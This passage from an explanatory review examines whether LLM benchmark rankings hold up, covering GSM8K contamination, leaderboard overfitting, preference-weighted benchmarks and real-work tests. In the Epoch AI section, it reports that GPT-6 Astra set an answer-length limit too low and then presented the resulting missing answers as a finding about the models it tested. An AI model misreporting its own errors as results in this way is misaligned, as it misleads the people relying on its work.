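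Two models account for 12 of those 31 reversals. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, fell from 12th to 20th when its score dropped from 82.6% to 75.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 16th to 11th. Most of the other reversals involve models within two points of each other on GSM8K, where chance alone would reorder some pairs.

Changing the prompt could affect a model's rank far more than changing the questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different worked examples and a different phrasing for the answer. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's score on GSM8K rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, which moved it from 55th place to 24th. Replacing the questions under the original prompt moved it only two places. This is the most extreme case, and the scoring program probably couldn't extract the model's answers under the first prompt. But it shows that a model's rank can hold on new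 questions without accurately reflecting its ability.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GSM8K is now too easy for the best models. The agreement between the two sets is good evidence that contamination hadn't substantially reordered this ranking, but we can't infer much from it about benchmarks that matter more to developers today.

### Did the models memorise the answers?

If a model has trained on the GSM8K test problems, it should find their text unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much probability each open model gave to the GSM8K test set, per character, and compared that with the model's drop on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (Their abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. They also report a Kendall's τ of 0.29, which fits 0.36 much better.)

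A τ of 0.29 means that in about 65% of pairs of models, the one that gave the GSM8K test set a higher probability also had the larger drop. That supports some role for memorisation, but several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test set the lowest probability and its instruction-trained version gave it the highest, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd gave it a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The Llemma models gave it high probabilities but had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

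Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K. Either could produce a drop even if the model had never seen a test item. The train-before-test studies try to equalise how much models have trained on similar problems.

Contamination also takes several forms, as Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability*. Training data may contain a test item word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, or a discussion of the benchmark. Searching for matching strings of words misses paraphrases, even when the training data are public. A model can also store an item without using it to answer, so finding the item in the data doesn't show that it raised the score.

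Braun tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question. Braun trained a simple classifier to use those activations to tell suspect items from clean ones, and corrected for ordinary differences between the two sets of text. The method detected no contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result had looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

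For now, a matched set of new questions is among the more convincing checks. Few benchmarks have one, which may be partly because of the cost. Paying GSM1k's writers and reviewers cost around $180,000.

### Rewritten problems and new ones

Rewriting old problems takes less work than writing new ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned benchmark problems into small programs that produce a new version with different numbers each time. Srivastava's results suggested substantial contamination on MATH, including among the leading models of the time. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple released the same year, applies a similar idea to GSM8K.

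Because the problem stays the same, a drop in score on the rewritten version is easier to attribute to memorised answers than a drop on an unrelated test. But a model that has memorised the method for a problem will pass every version of it. If two models differ mainly in how many of the old solution methods were in their training data, their ranking could still be misleading after the numbers are changed. Variations of existing problems also cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems, as Zhang and colleagues note.

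New contests and research papers avoid this, but their difficulty varies. On the monthly ArXivMath editions described earlier, the order of five leading models held in 19 of 20 month-to-month comparisons between pairs from August to October 2026, even though their scores fell by very different amounts in October. That is encouraging for models this strong, but there were only five, and the gaps between some of them were wide.

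Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell furthest, but that doesn't show that the model had memorised the September problems. Braun warns that items from different dates usually differ in topic and vocabulary, enough that a classifier with no access to the model can often tell them apart. October's papers may have suited Kimi less well. GSM1k mostly avoids this problem because its writers imitated the old set, whereas research papers aren't written to match the previous month's.

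### Public and hidden rankings

Rankings held up less well in a 2025 competition for agents that help to run and maintain industrial equipment. The competition used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark with tasks about machines such as chillers and hydraulic pumps, and 149 teams took part. Teams could see their place on a public leaderboard, but the organisers also ran a hidden evaluation. Patel and colleagues report these results from a separate analysis of the competition:

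| Track | Teams compared | ρ between public and hidden ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 |

On the execution track, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking might have been moderately useful, useless or misleading, so Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The interval does rule out agreement as strong as that found on ImageNet or GSM1k.

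The planning result is more solid. A ρ of 0.69 means that the two rankings agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs of teams. Average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. The 20 teams also had only eight different scores on the public leaderboard, so at least 16 of the 190 pairs were tied and the public ranking couldn't separate them.

The teams may have overfitted to the public tasks, since a team that submits many versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one that was lucky on those tasks. But chance errors and a narrow range of ability would also lower the correlation. If mostly the stronger teams reached the hidden evaluation, the comparison resembles the one among GSM1k's top 28 models more than the one among all 63, but with far fewer entries. The figures above can't separate these explanations.

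### Ranking systems by predictive validity

Patel and colleagues use the competition to argue that leaderboards should reward systems whose results carry over to new conditions. They propose three tests, in order of how much the conditions change:

- **Held-out scenarios.** Split a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in each part, and compare the rankings on the two parts. Failing this would be a serious problem, but passing it shows little.
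- **New subsets.** Rank systems on all but one kind of task and test them on the kind left out. A ranking based on chillers, for instance, might not hold for hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the equipment ("Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06"), shift the dates or add irrelevant details. A system that has really solved the task should do equally well.

They then combine average performance and stability in one score for each system c:

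PV(c) = α × (average score) − β × (spread of its ranks across the tests) − γ × (interquartile range of its scores).

The spread is a standard deviation, and the interquartile range is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the system's scores on individual scenarios. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Patel and colleagues plan to choose the weights that best match the rankings on new subsets and altered wording. They haven't fitted the weights yet and don't regard the formula as final.

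Suppose α is 1, β is 0.05 and γ is 0. System P averages 0.80 and comes 1st, 4th and 7th on the three tests, so its ranks have a standard deviation of 2.45 and its PV is 0.68. System Q averages 0.75 and comes 3rd every time, so its PV is 0.75, higher than P's. Ranking Q above P seems reasonable for someone who needs predictable results.

But P would get the same penalty if it came 7th on the easiest test and 1st on the hardest, a pattern most buyers would welcome. A system that always comes last gets no penalty for spread. The last term also behaves oddly when scenarios are marked pass or fail. The interquartile range is 0 for a system that passes 80% of them, 1 for one that passes 70%, and 0 again for one that passes 20%.

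A more basic problem is that the PV score differs from predictive validity as Patel and colleagues define it. Their definition is the correlation between systems' ranks on the original tasks and their ranks on new ones, which is a property of a ranking and not of any single system. The PV score is an average with penalties for inconsistency. Calculating it requires running the systems on the new tasks, which already gives their results on those tasks. The score would be most useful if it predicted results on a further set of tasks, which is worth testing separately.

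To their credit, Patel and colleagues say in advance what would refute them. Their position needs four things to be true:

1. ρ between the original and new rankings is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
2. Systems in the original top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of the random splits.
3. Higher average scores go with more variable results, with a correlation above 0.2.
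4. The top ten by PV and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, counted as the systems on both lists divided by the systems on either.

Some of these conditions would be too easy to meet. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, have an expected correlation of only 0.8, so chance alone could meet the first condition. For the fourth, replacing one system in the top ten lowers the overlap to 0.82, because the two lists then share 9 of 11 systems. The thresholds would be more informative if they depended on how well each ranking agreed with a repeat of itself.

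### Matching preferences

Another way to judge a ranking is to ask whether it matches the models people prefer. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether giving some benchmark items more weight than others could improve the match. Their method, BenchAlign, gives a model the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where each x is the model's mark on an item and each w is the weight of that item. For every pair in which model i should rank above model j, the method counts a penalty of log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), and it looks for the weights that make the total penalty smallest. The penalty for a pair is 0.13 if the right model leads by 2, 0.69 if they tie and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The two-parameter model in item response theory also weights items, but according to how well they agree with the other items. BenchAlign weights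 them by how well they agree with a ranking from outside.

Gutierrez and colleagues used answers from 4,364 models on about 21,000 items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including MATH and GPQA. They learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. These are the values of ρ with four target rankings:

| Target ranking | All items equal | Best single task | Learned weights |
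|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

In the first row, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 54% to 78%. Metabench and tinyBenchmarks, the shortened tests described earlier, did little or no better than the full set of items. This is expected, because they were designed to reproduce benchmark scores, which predicted the target poorly in this case.

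These targets are rankings based on reward models' scores, not votes. The reward models, named after the commas, are programs that other researchers had trained to predict which answers people or GPT-4 would prefer. Gutierrez and colleagues used them to score each language model's answers to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and treated the resulting order as the true one. The weights may therefore reflect whatever the reward models score highly. For example, if the reward models mainly give higher scores to models trained to chat, items on which chat training happens to help may get high weights. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture the variety of human preferences, and the second row shows how much the results depend on which reward model they use.

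The published margins of error for the share of pairs, about one point either way, are also too narrow. They are the size one would get by treating thousands of pairs as independent, although each model appears in many of them. The formula also allows negative weights, which would lower a model's score for a right answer. Such weights might improve the match with a target ranking, but they would be hard to defend on a leaderboard.

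BenchAlign needs a lot of data, usually roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 items. Some sets of as few as 20 models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found those sets by trying many and seeing which worked best. They failed to find such sets when they chose models by family and generation. The method also requires an existing, trustworthy preference ranking of the models used in fitting. It could then save effort on later models, as long as the relationship between items and preferences stays the same.

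LMArena has real votes, but the evidence on agreement with them is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how many models are compared. Voters' preferences may also be the wrong target. In the RehearsalBench study of business forecasts, LMArena's ranking matched the ranking of models on real outcomes little better than chance. A person comparing two answers can quickly judge tone and clarity but may not notice that one forecast is worse.

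### Real work

The most direct test of a ranking is to give the models real work. Gutierrez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues that found that scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance. If that holds generally, a hospital couldn't rely on MedQA rank to choose a model.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Lee had put Astra two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two results are compatible because 11 tasks are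 too few to detect so small a difference.

According to Hong and colleagues, all of this work, including the work that scored 65%, would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

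The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense for tracking what remains to be automated, but if Astra was worse at the task, the tie at 65% slightly understates Fable's usefulness.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. The index could still order the models perfectly, because this result concerns their absolute performance. A company deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know if the best model is good enough, which it can't learn from any ranking.

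A company choosing between models also needs the ranking for its own kind of work. In November 2026, the industry research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. Lee's ranking by subject had already shown a similar weakness in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so it was useful for anticipating a later version's weakness on a new benchmark.
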